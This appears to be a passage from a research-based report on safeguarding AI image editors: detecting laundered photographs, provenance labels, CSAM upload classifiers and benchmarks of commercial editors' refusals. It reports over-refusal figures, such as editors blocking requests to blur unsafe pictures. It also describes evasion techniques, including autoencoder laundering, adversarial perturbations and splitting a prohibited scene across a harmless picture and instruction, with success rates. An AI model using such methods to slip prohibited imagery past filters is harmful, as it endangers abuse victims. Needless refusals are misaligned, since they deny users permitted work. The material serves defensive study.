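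Pandey took 200 pictures from each of several generators, matched them with real photographs of the same size, and tested eight autoencoders. The cut-off allowed 5% of the real photographs to be wrongly flagged. For four Stable Diffusion versions, the generator's exact decoder detected 94% to 100% of its pictures, while near-identical versions of the same decoders detected only 7% to 42%.

The clearest example is Stable Diffusion XL, whose official release includes two versions of the autoencoder with only slightly different weights. In the main comparison, one version detected 7% of the pictures and the other detected all of them. Pandey found the matching version only after the expected one had failed, so an investigator who tried only the expected version would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

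A match with a decoder is good evidence that an image passed through it. The same score separated real photographs from their own round-trip copies almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. But a laundered photograph and an invented picture have both passed through the decoder and can both match it, so investigators would still need something like the laundering detector to tell them apart.

The method also requires a copy of the decoder, which is a serious obstacle with commercial services. OpenAI has released a decoder for DALL·E 3, but it caught only 34.5% to 38% of that model's pictures, and Pandey could not confirm that the service used it. On a collection of web pictures from unknown generators, the best single autoencoder caught 37%. Common processing after generation also weakens the trace, and it lowered the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points in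 controlled tests. The trace is therefore most useful when investigators have an unprocessed file and a downloadable model they suspect, perhaps from a seized computer.

### When "synthetic" is correct but misleading

A detector that labels a laundered photograph synthetic may be right about the file, because a generative model did produce its pixels. But an investigator of abuse imagery needs to know whether the picture shows a real person and whether the event happened. The label helps to answer these questions if a model generated the whole scene from noise, but not if it redrew a photograph.

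The safest conclusion from a positive result is that a generative model has probably handled the file. To treat the result as evidence that there is no victim, an investigator would also need a reason to think that the model was not given a photograph. Classifying files as real, laundered or fully synthetic is more useful than classifying them only as real or synthetic, but it is still a simplification. The tests at strength 0 do not show at what strength the face is no longer the original person's.

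Detectors can also mistake unedited photographs for synthetic ones, because phones now use neural networks to process pictures as they take them, which leaves traces similar to those of image generators. *LAION-Mobile* (2026), an evaluation on a million smartphone photographs, found that false-alarm rates at one common cut-off ranged from 0% to 98.1%, depending on the detector. A rate of 0% does not necessarily mean a detector is accurate, since one that labels every image real also achieves it. The false alarms came from the phones' processing and the detectors' training data, and the brightness of the scene did not explain them.

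Some cameras go further and invent detail. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes digital zoom that can fill in a licence plate the lens could not resolve, or subtly change a face, sometimes enough to alter the person's apparent identity. A viewer would normally accept such a picture as authentic because it came from a camera. A verdict of "real" can therefore also mislead investigators who rely on a small detail to identify someone.

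### What provenance labels record

Detectors have to infer a picture's history from its pixels, but an editing program can record in a provenance label that the picture was made from an uploaded photograph. The three kinds of label relevant here differ in how much of that history they can hold.

C2PA metadata, a signed record attached to the file, can hold the most information, including what software did to the picture. The record begins with "created" for a new picture, but for an edited one it can begin with "opened" and point to the earlier file as an "ingredient". A complete record for a near-copy would therefore point back to the original photograph.

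The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, maintains a list of *digital source types* that programs can include in this record or in a picture's ordinary metadata. It has separate terms for a camera photograph, a picture made wholly by generative AI, a picture edited with generative AI, and minor algorithmic enhancement. A sharpened photograph that a model has completely redrawn could plausibly fit more than one of these terms, so the label depends on which one the software's developer chose.

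Unlike C2PA metadata, SynthID's signal is in the pixels. Finding it shows that a participating company's software produced the file, but not whether the software started from a photograph. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI presents the watermark as a complement to C2PA metadata and acknowledges that no single method is enough. The card does not describe any difference between the marks on an edited photograph and those on a new picture.

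The distinction can disappear at several points:

- **When the editor saves the file.** The program may record that AI generated the picture without linking it to the upload. Hidden watermarks in the original may not survive either, as Yang, Li and colleagues found.
- **When the file travels.** A screenshot does not carry the original file's metadata, and many online services remove metadata from uploads. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive, but it holds less information about the input. What remains may show that AI was involved and nothing about the photograph.
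- **When a platform displays a label.** Major social media platforms tag pictures that people have edited with generative AI as well as pictures that began as AI output. If both get the same words, as with the "Made with AI" tag on the reporter's old Enron picture, readers cannot tell which kind they are looking at.

Labels also depend on cooperation. Someone who runs a downloaded model can produce a near-copy without a label, so a missing label is not evidence that the file came from a camera. A C2PA record that still lists the source image as an ingredient helps an investigator most, because it can show that a photograph existed even if a detector classifies the file as synthetic.

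### Warnings about abuse imagery

The experiments show that laundering can fool detectors, but not how often offenders use it to hide photographs of real abuse. In 2024, Mandelli and colleagues described a hypothetical offender who photographs sensitive scenes, including child abuse, and passes the pictures through an autoencoder, but they tested the method on ordinary portraits and other harmless photographs. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* repeated the warning in 2025 and called laundering "a concrete threat in forensic contexts", but it too described the failure to flag harmful material as a potential consequence.

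NCMEC's figures on uploaded abuse files do not show how often people disguise real photographs as synthetic ones, because the figures do not count those attempts separately. The number of files labelled as AI-generated does not show this either, because it would include any photograph that was disguised successfully.

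## Screening the uploaded picture

If a check on the upload identifies a prohibited photograph, the service can refuse the request before the editor makes a near-copy. Hash lists cover only known material, so services usually add a *classifier*, a program trained to sort pictures into categories such as safe and unsafe. Its result is an estimate, so it can miss unsafe pictures or flag safe ones.

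### From a picture to a decision

As Qu, Shen and colleagues explain in *UnsafeBench* (2024), a conventional classifier has two parts, one that represents the picture and one that judges it. A decision takes four steps:

1. An image encoder converts the picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. Many classifiers use CLIP for this.
2. A much smaller component, the *head*, converts the embedding into a score.
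3. The service compares the score with a threshold that it has chosen.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the service blocks the request, sends the picture to a human reviewer or reports the user. It may do all three.

In a common design, the score is

s = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the embedding, w holds one learned weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the encoder. Other heads, such as the widely used classifier Q16, compare the picture's embedding with reference embeddings. Q16 has one reference for acceptable pictures and one for objectionable ones, and it gives the picture the label of the closer reference.

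Pictures with similar content have similar embeddings, even if their pixels differ, so a near-copy should receive about the same score as the original photograph.

A service can also have a vision-language model check the picture against a written policy. Qu and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4V, asking three differently worded questions about each picture and taking the majority answer. The overall score was 0.61 with the simplest question and 0.71 with the best one. In 2024 this cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 pictures, which Qu and colleagues considered impractical for large collections. By September 2026, OpenAI was using a reasoning model to check all the text and pictures that users submitted to ChatGPT Images 2.5.

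Different flags can lead to different actions. Google's Content Safety API, a tool for finding abuse imagery, gives each file a review priority so that people can look at the most likely cases first. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists blocking, human review, action against the account and added friction for repeat offenders as possible responses.

### Nudity, age, abuse and real people

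Nudity is relatively easy to detect because developers can legally collect many nude pictures of adults for training. But a nudity classifier does not distinguish a lawful picture of an adult from an abuse picture of a child.

Age classifiers address part of that problem. Many find each face in a picture and estimate the person's age, and some also use the body. The service can flag the picture if the youngest estimate is below 18. People just under and just over 18 often look alike, so a service that wants to miss very few minors has to set a higher cut-off, which will also flag many young adults.

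US law defines CSAM by two elements, sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18, which suggests combining a nudity check with an age check. Requiring both checks to flag a picture misses more than either check would alone. If one caught 90% of the relevant pictures and the other 88%, and their errors were independent, both would flag only 79%. Nudity is also an imperfect stand-in for sexually explicit conduct, since a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath can show one without the other.

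A dedicated CSAM classifier is trained on confirmed abuse images. Thorn built one, and Hive's *Expanding Our CSAM Detection API* (2024) announced that the content-moderation company would offer it to customers alongside hash matching. Developers need to choose such a tool deliberately, because a general-purpose moderation API may not detect CSAM in pictures. OpenAI's Moderation API accepts pictures, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and OpenAI warns developers not to use the API as a substitute for CSAM detection.

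Checks for a real person matter most for intimate images and deepfakes. OpenAI (2025) listed the transformation of uploaded pictures and photorealism among the new risks of building image generation into GPT-4o. A face detector can find a person in an upload, but telling a photograph from a drawing or an AI-generated portrait requires another classifier. That classifier has the same problem as the forensic detectors, which give conflicting results on photographs that have already been through a generative model. Even a correct result shows only that the picture contains a real person, not who they are or whether they agreed to the edit.

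### OpenAI's checks for abuse imagery

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a large AI company handles uploads. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known CSAM from its own child-safety team and from a library vetted by Thorn. It also runs Thorn's classifier on uploaded content to find abuse material not on those lists. Human experts look at content only after a classifier has flagged it.

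OpenAI's child-safety team reports all the CSAM uploads and requests it finds to NCMEC and immediately bans the accounts. If there are signs that a child is still being abused, the team investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplementary report. When an upload comes through another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, who can then ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who fail to fix a persistent problem. An investigations team looks for banned users who open new accounts.

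In many of the cases that OpenAI describes, users ask for text rather than a picture. Some upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT for a detailed description, and others include them in a sexual role-play. A check on finished pictures would miss these requests, but an upload check can catch them.

In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a reasoning model also checks the inputs, and the service blocks the generation if the model finds that any text or picture breaks the rules. OpenAI's published test results for this product cover the safety system as a whole, so they do not show how many prohibited uploads this check would catch.

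The law makes such a test difficult for CSAM. OpenAI notes that in the United States it is illegal to stress-test AI models with abuse material, even if it is simulated. The company wants legislation to protect responsible detection work and has supported a New York bill for that purpose. Until such protection exists, outsiders have to judge upload checks for CSAM partly from tests on other kinds of pictures.

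### What the reporting figures count

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content, an increase of 69% in both. These totals combine uploads with attempts to generate abuse material. They also include supplementary reports and can count the same picture more than once if it appears in several accounts. More users, better detection or more abuse could each explain some of the rise.

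NCMEC's figures for the whole industry separate the two kinds of behaviour better. For 2025, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. That total matches the sum of three groups in NCMEC's more detailed breakdown:

| Reported behaviour | Reports in 2025 | Share of the 182,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ | 80% |
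| Uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material | 30,000+ | 16% |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ | 4% |

In about 96% of these reports, a user gave an AI tool a file. In the largest group, the file was abuse material, which an upload check could in principle have recognised. In the group with text prompts, the upload may have been an ordinary photograph of a child, and only the prompt may have revealed the offence. The largest group is not a count of edited pictures, because the word "engage" could also cover a request for a description.

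The breakdown depends on what companies tell NCMEC. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn criticised the reporting form in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* for having a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies tick it for newly generated pictures, text prompts, attempts to upload known abuse images, and old abuse images in training data. Amazon ticked it about 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, and newspapers and lawmakers took the reports as evidence of a large volume of AI-generated abuse imagery. According to Amazon, none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. They came from comparing training data with hashes of known CSAM.

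Many of the files Amazon reported to NCMEC were not CSAM. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon wanted to avoid missing anything. The reports did not include the files or even their hashes, so NCMEC could not separate the real cases from the mistakes. A low threshold is easier to defend when a company is cleaning a training collection, because a false match removes only one picture. If a service applied the same policy to uploads and skipped human review, an innocent user could lose their account and face a police inquiry because of a false match.

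### Measured error rates for unsafe pictures

*UnsafeBench* is a useful public test because it compares real and AI-generated pictures. Qu and colleagues collected real pictures from LAION-5B, an index of images on the web, and AI-generated ones from the gallery Lexica. Three of the researchers labelled them by hand, leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures in 11 categories. The collection contains no CSAM.

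The researchers measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

*Precision* is the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the results for sexual content:

| Classifier | F1 on real pictures | F1 on AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
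| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training data explains part of the pattern. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real pictures and did worse on AI-generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained only on AI-generated pictures and did better on them. Artistic styles also caused many of the errors. Qu and colleagues used an image-to-image model to restyle a small set of unsafe photographs, and classifiers trained on real pictures generally became less accurate as the style grew stronger. A near-copy still looks like a photograph, so it should be easier to classify than a painting, but the experiment did not test near-copies separately.

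Results were much worse for hateful pictures, a category that overlaps with extremist propaganda. Q16 missed 30.6% of them and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe pictures in that part of the test. GPT-4V missed 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures. Both failed to recognise some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

These classifiers are more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The human labels also limit how much the scores mean, because the labellers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Some of a classifier's "errors" are therefore on pictures about which careful people disagree.

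### Measured error rates for children and abuse imagery

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. They were studying training data rather than uploads, and wanted to know whether software could find all the pictures of children in a collection. Child-safety organisations recommend removing those pictures when the collection also contains adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two.

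They counted anyone under 18 as a child and included drawings and pictures that show only part of the body. One test collection had 1,675 pictures with a child and 8,262 without. The other, taken from a collection of pictures with faces, had 237 with a child and 1,748 without. The table shows the methods that found the most children with and without captions.

| Test collection | Method | Children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
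|---|---|---|---|
| General web pictures | LLaVA, picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| General web pictures | LLaVA with the caption, plus a list of words for children | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| Pictures with faces | Amazon Rekognition, picture only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Pictures with faces | Amazon Rekognition, plus a language model reading the caption | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best method found 94% of the children but wrongly flagged more than a third of the other pictures. It also relied on captions, which are common in training data but usually absent from uploads. A user's instruction cannot replace a caption, because "make it brighter" does not describe who is in the picture. The picture-only results are therefore a closer comparison for an upload check, and they found 86% to 88% of the children.

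The choice of test pictures can make a detector look much better. Creţu and colleagues mention another evaluation in which a similar model found 99% of children. They think this figure may be too high because that evaluation used only child pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and it did not count drawings.

Finding a child is also a much broader task than finding abuse. Most pictures of children are harmless, and a service that blocked them all would make its editor useless for family photographs. There is little public evidence on the accuracy of CSAM classifiers. Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse* (2024) reports that Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, said extensive testing had substantially reduced false positives and false negatives in the Thorn classifier, but he would not share the statistics. Guo argued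 that platforms would have no interest in a tool if "99 out of a hundred things the tool is flagging aren't correct".

Thorn's *Safer Impact Report* (2026) counts more than 3.84 million files that its image and video classifiers flagged as possible new CSAM in 2025. The figure shows that companies use the classifiers on a large scale, but not how many of the flagged files were CSAM or how many abuse files the classifiers missed.

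### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce Guo's figure of 99 wrong flags in 100 if prohibited pictures are rare enough.

Suppose users upload a million pictures and 100 of them are prohibited. A classifier that detects 95% of prohibited pictures finds 95 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers receive about 1,095 pictures, and only about one in 12 is prohibited.

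The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

precision = p · d / [p · d + (1 − p) · f]

where p is the share of uploads that are prohibited, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
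| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

A false-positive rate of 1% would thus produce the tool that Guo said nobody wanted. Precision in a benchmark is also a poor guide to precision in use. When LLaVA examined pictures without captions, 62% of its flags were correct, but 17% of the test pictures showed a child. If only 1% had, the same error rates would have left 7.5% of its flags correct.

This arithmetic is a strong reason not to ban or report users on a classifier's score alone. A second check can help a great deal. If reviewers in the hypothetical case confirmed 95% of the true alarms and mistakenly confirmed 1% of the false ones, about 90 prohibited pictures and 10 harmless ones would remain. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a picture that misleads the classifier may also mislead a reviewer, especially about whether somebody is 17 or 19.

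Blocking a single edit is milder than reporting a user, and a service might accept many wrong refusals to stop one abuse picture. In the hypothetical case, automatic blocking would inconvenience about one user in 1,000, while automatic reporting would send NCMEC about 1,000 false accusations. US companies have a legal duty to report CSAM once they become aware of it, so the difference between suspected and confirmed CSAM matters.

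### How commercial filters react to a picture

Companies do not publish their upload filters, but *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect way to study them. Its purpose is to protect personal photographs from unwanted AI edits. Earlier methods tried to disrupt the model that generates the picture, which worked poorly on commercial editors. MIRAGE instead alters a harmless photograph so that a filter classifies it as prohibited content and the editor rejects it.

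The method makes small changes across the photograph to bring its embedding closer to those of sexually explicit pictures and phrases. A viewer still sees the same photograph, although stronger changes leave visible flaws. Nasery and colleagues could not inspect the companies' filters, so they worked with eight public models, most similar to CLIP, and hoped the effect would carry over to those filters.

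In a June 2026 test of 148 protected photographs, each paired with an editing instruction, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused all of them, Google's Nano Banana 2 refused 88.5%, and xAI's Grok Imagine refused 94.0%. For 48 of the photographs, the instruction was only to put the person in an office. The editors therefore refused harmless edits of harmless pictures, apparently because of what their filters found in the upload.

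These results suggest that commercial filters rely on representations similar to those in public models, and that a high enough score for the picture can block a request regardless of the instruction. However, each photograph came with only one instruction, so the experiment did not test different wordings with the same picture. The researchers also counted every refusal, including any that came from a check on the finished picture.

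The kind of prohibited content made a large difference. On the 48 photographs of people, Nasery and colleagues compared versions that imitated sexual content with versions that imitated graphic violence:

| Editor | Refused, imitating sexual content | Refused, imitating violence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 100% | 72.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 27.1% |
| Grok Imagine | 100% | 95.8% |

This helps explain the high miss rate that Yang, Wu and colleagues measured for an older Google editor, since their unsafe pictures also covered violence and hate. Both results are possible if Google's filters are strict about sexual content and lenient about violence. An average miss rate over many categories may therefore be a poor guide to how an editor treats sexual or abuse imagery.

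Grok's refusals also varied considerably between early and mid-June, possibly because xAI had updated its system without announcing it. Any measured error rate for a commercial service may therefore be out of date within weeks.

MIRAGE also shows that changes a viewer hardly notices can make a filter flag a harmless photograph, a weakness that arises because the filter's score depends on features people don't use when they judge a picture. Nasery and colleagues cite separate research that exploits the same kind of weakness to get prohibited content past moderation. They argue that causing false refusals is easier, because companies worry more about legal and reputational damage from harmful pictures than about annoying users with wrong refusals, and so set strict thresholds.

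### What the upload does not contain

An upload check examines the photograph before the model alters it, and for CSAM the photograph alone is enough to make the decision. For most other pictures, the decision also depends on consent, context and the planned edit, which no classifier can determine from the pixels, however accurate it is.

A nudity score cannot show whether the person pictured consented, so a service needs another source for that information. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people request the removal of sexual pictures taken of them before they turned 18, and gives participating companies hashes of those pictures. A match with one of these hashes means that the person shown objects to the picture. In 2025 Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions concerning over 273,000 images and videos.

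Context is equally hard to recover from the picture. A photograph of a wounded civilian may come from a newspaper or a propaganda channel, and a picture of a child's rash may be meant for a doctor. Account history can offer clues, but it isn't part of the picture.

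## Judging the picture and the instruction together

Whether a request is acceptable can depend on what the user wants done with the picture. "Improve the quality" is harmless for a landscape but not for an abuse image. Blurring the victim's face in a photograph of a street attack would usually reduce the harm, while sharpening the face could increase it.

Separate filters for pictures and text cannot distinguish between those last two requests. Suppose a service blocks a request if either the picture or the instruction scores above a cut-off. The picture filter gives both requests the same result because they contain the same picture, and the text filter passes both because neither instruction contains harmful words. The service has to allow both edits or block both, so to allow only the blurring, it has to screen the picture and the instruction together.

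### The EditSafetyBench experiment

Yang and colleagues designed the EditSafetyBench experiment to test whether existing editors consider both the picture and the instruction. Its 660 pictures come from UnsafeBench, with 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones in each of 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public health and spam. Half of the pictures in each group were AI-generated. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers scored the collection with OpenAI's Moderation API and took the lowest-scoring safe pictures and the highest-scoring unsafe ones. The safe pictures averaged 0.0009 and the unsafe ones 0.3255.

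The researchers paired each picture with the same nine instructions, which made 5,940 requests. Besides the three neutral and three risk-reducing edits, they used three *unsafe-intent edits*, which asked the editor to emphasise harmful content, add it or make it more persuasive. Because the wording never varied, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

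The researchers sent all the requests to four systems:

- Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image ("Gemini" in the tables)
- OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini ("GPT")
- Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, which programs reach through an API
- Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a downloadable model from the same family, which they ran on their own machines

They counted a request as blocked if the system refused it or kept returning an error. Three measures summarise the results:

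| Measure | Requests it covers | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API | Qwen local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Intent Refusal (higher is better) | Unsafe-intent edits of all pictures | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Unsafe Neutral Refusal (higher is better) | Neutral edits of unsafe pictures | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Safe Over-Refusal (lower is better) | Neutral edits of safe pictures and risk-reducing edits of all pictures | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

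The Google and OpenAI editors blocked most requests that openly asked for something harmful but let through more than three-quarters of the neutral edits of unsafe pictures.

### Little sign of joint screening

The share of requests blocked for each combination of picture and instruction gives a more detailed view:

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API | Qwen local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
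| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Unsafe intent | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

When the instruction was harmful, the picture had almost no effect on the Google and OpenAI editors' decisions. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the text dominates the decision. The small effect is not a fault in itself, because by their own standard a system should block every edit with unsafe intent, whatever the picture.

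The results for neutral and risk-reducing edits of unsafe pictures are better evidence on joint screening. An editor that took account of what each instruction would do to the picture should block many more neutral edits than risk-reducing ones. Google's editor blocked 24.2% of neutral edits and 20.2% of risk-reducing ones, and OpenAI's blocked 22.4% and 20.5%. Separate filters for the picture and the instruction would produce much the same pattern. Both editors blocked about a fifth of the requests to blur, obscure or soften unsafe content. The Safe Over-Refusal score partly hides this problem because it averages those requests with edits of safe pictures.

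A single combined score for the picture and the text is not enough either. Yang and colleagues also ran the pairs through OpenAI's Moderation API. Unsafe pictures scored 0.195 on average with a neutral edit, such as adjusting the brightness, and 0.219 with a risk-reducing one, such as hiding harmful content. The risk-reducing requests were rated slightly more harmful, perhaps because they mentioned harmful content. The API estimates whether a message contains harmful material, not whether an edit would make a picture more or less harmful.

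OpenAI's editor blocked every request with one unsafe-intent instruction but allowed a third of those with another, although both instructions had the same text-only moderation score. Yang and colleagues suspect that the editor reacted to particular words. Another possibility is that it treats requests to add harmful content differently from requests to emphasise what is already there. The purpose was plain in all three instructions, so the high block rates apply only to blunt requests.

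The picture's general theme mattered too. OpenAI's editor blocked 68.5% of unsafe-intent edits to 200 everyday photographs, compared with 81.5% for the benchmark's safe pictures, many of which touch on sensitive subjects. For neutral and risk-reducing edits of the everyday photographs, OpenAI's editor blocked 0.7% and Google's blocked 3.6%. The paper compares these two rates with 11.5% and 14.0%, but those figures include edits of unsafe pictures. For the benchmark's safe pictures alone, the rates work out at 7.0% for OpenAI and 10.9% for Google. The drop is still large, so the picture clearly had some effect on what both editors blocked.

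Whether a picture was AI-generated made little difference to whether it was allowed. For the Google and OpenAI editors, the allow rates for AI-generated and other pictures differed by less than two percentage points.

### Sexual, political and hateful pictures

The average block rates hide large differences between categories. For each category, the researchers report the share of requests that a system allowed across all nine instructions. Three of the nine were harmful, so an editor that ignored the picture and blocked only those three would allow 66.7% of requests.

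Sexual pictures had by far the strongest effect on the decision:

| Editor | Requests allowed, safe pictures in the sexual category | Requests allowed, unsafe pictures in the sexual category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 65.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT | 60.4% | 14.8% |
| Qwen API | 95.9% | 38.1% |

The rates also show that OpenAI's and Google's editors blocked most requests to edit sexual pictures even when the wording wasn't harmful. OpenAI's 14.8% means that its editor let through 40 of 270 requests. Even if all 40 were neutral or risk-reducing, the editor blocked 140 of the 180 requests of those two kinds, or 78%. The same calculation gives at least 63% for Google's editor. For these pictures, the upload alone was therefore usually enough to stop an edit. A drawback is that OpenAI's editor must also have blocked at least 50 of the 90 requests to make the pictures less explicit or less identifiable.

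In each of the ten categories other than sexual content, OpenAI's editor blocked at most 16% of the neutral and risk-reducing edits of unsafe pictures. An average across all 11 categories therefore understates how well the editor recognised sexual content and overstates how well it recognised the rest.

Yang and colleagues think the difference reflects the long history of nudity detection. The image classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. Their average F1 score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. In the hate category, the picture had no visible effect on OpenAI's editor, which allowed 68.1% of requests with unsafe pictures and 65.9% of those with safe ones. Both rates are close to the 66.7% expected if the editor ignored the picture.

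OpenAI's editor allowed 70.4% of requests with unsafe political pictures, while Google's allowed 34.8%. Yet OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibits political content and Google's does not address it, according to Yang and colleagues' comparison of the policies.

The benchmark's categories come from a 2022 OpenAI content policy, which counted politicians, ballot boxes and protests as political content. Many services would allow users to brighten a photograph of a protest. The ideal Unsafe Neutral Refusal score for such a service would be well below 100%, so some of the allowed edits in the benchmark are not failures.

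### The same model with and without a service around it

The two Qwen systems show how much a hosting service can add to a model. Yang and colleagues say the hosted editor is based on the model they ran locally. The local model refused no requests. The hosted editor never explicitly refused any either, but it returned persistent errors for 1.7% of requests with safe pictures and 11.8% of those with unsafe ones.

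The hosted Qwen editor more likely filters the picture than the text, although Yang and colleagues suggest that it filters the text in a basic way. In their tests, it blocked between 11.0% and 12.3% of requests with unsafe pictures, whatever the instruction, and between 1.5% and 2.1% of requests with safe pictures. Sexual pictures accounted for nearly half of the blocked requests with unsafe pictures. The editor therefore had the opposite weakness to the Google and OpenAI editors, since its blocking depended a little on the picture and hardly at all on the instruction.

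Qwen's developer documentation page *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* describes a filter that could explain the errors. The filter screens prompts, reference pictures and generated pictures, and developers do not need to switch it on. However, the page lists a different error code for blocked content from the one the researchers recorded, so this filter may not have caused the errors.

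The large American companies also seem to rely on checks outside the model. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused requests. When the task was to produce a picture, every refusal was a block by the surrounding system, whereas GPT-5 usually wrote its own refusals in text tasks.

NVIDIA's page for the Qwen editor links to the version that Yang and colleagues tested and lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A small company can put such a downloadable model into its own app, but the safety checks from Alibaba's service do not come with it, so the app may not refuse any requests unless the company adds its own checks.

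### How far the results apply to near-copies

EditSafetyBench comes closest to testing laundering with its neutral edits. One instruction was to improve the picture's overall quality while preserving its content, which is a request for a near-copy. The researchers had doubts about whether services should refuse such edits. They did not examine the outputs, so an allowed request may have produced a near-copy, a heavily altered picture or even a safer version of the original.

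The benchmark contains no CSAM, so it can't measure how often the editors would block abuse images. Their high block rates for sexual pictures make it plausible that they would stop many abuse images too, but an editor that recognises adult nudity well could still miss an abuse image that contains no nudity.

The tested editors are also no longer the newest. Alibaba Cloud's editing guide now uses qwen-image-3.0-pro, and both Google and OpenAI have released several newer image models. OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 include "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to detect potentially malicious edits. This analysis may therefore help most when an ordinary photograph comes with a harmful request. Catching a bland request to enhance a prohibited photograph would still depend largely on the picture check. Yang and colleagues did not test this system, and OpenAI's published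 tests give no separate result for the combined analysis.

### When both parts look harmless

In EditSafetyBench, the danger is always in the picture, the instruction or both. But a harmless picture and a harmless instruction can combine to produce a harmful result, and filters that check the two separately are weakest in these cases.

To test this case, Lee and colleagues wrote 781 descriptions of prohibited pictures and turned each into several kinds of request. The text-only version described the whole scene in a prompt, while the editing version split it between a picture and an instruction that each looked innocent alone. Three AI models then judged whether the system had produced harmful content. Their average ratings correlated strongly (0.96) with those of three human annotators on a sample of the responses.

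| System | Harmful result, text-only request | Harmful result, picture and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% |

Dividing the scene made harmful results somewhat more common for the two commercial systems. The rate for GPT-5 rose further, to 34.8%, when the request combined more than one source picture. Qwen-Image produced harmful results more often from text alone. Like other open models, it generates pictures whether or not the request is safe, so its lower rate for editing may only mean it carried out the edits less successfully.

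Near-copies are easier to catch at upload, because the uploaded picture already shows the prohibited content. When the picture and the instruction each supply only part of that content, a service has to predict the result from both or wait and check the finished picture.

### Building a guard that can change its verdict

Yang and colleagues suggest building a joint check from a *policy-adaptive guard*, which is a vision-language model that checks a picture against a written policy, and a set of rules based on the user's intention, such as allowing an edit that blurs an unsafe picture but blocking one that makes it less safe. Researchers have built several policy-adaptive guards, but none of those described here takes the user's edit instruction as input.

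Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained one called SafeGuard-VL in two stages, starting from Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL:

1. The model learns to describe unsafe pictures. Its original captions for about 100,000 such pictures tended to leave out the explicit details, so a second model added them. SafeGuard-VL then trained on the fuller captions.
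2. The model learns to apply policies. It receives a picture and a written policy, decides whether the picture is safe under that policy, and earns a reward when its answer matches the correct label.

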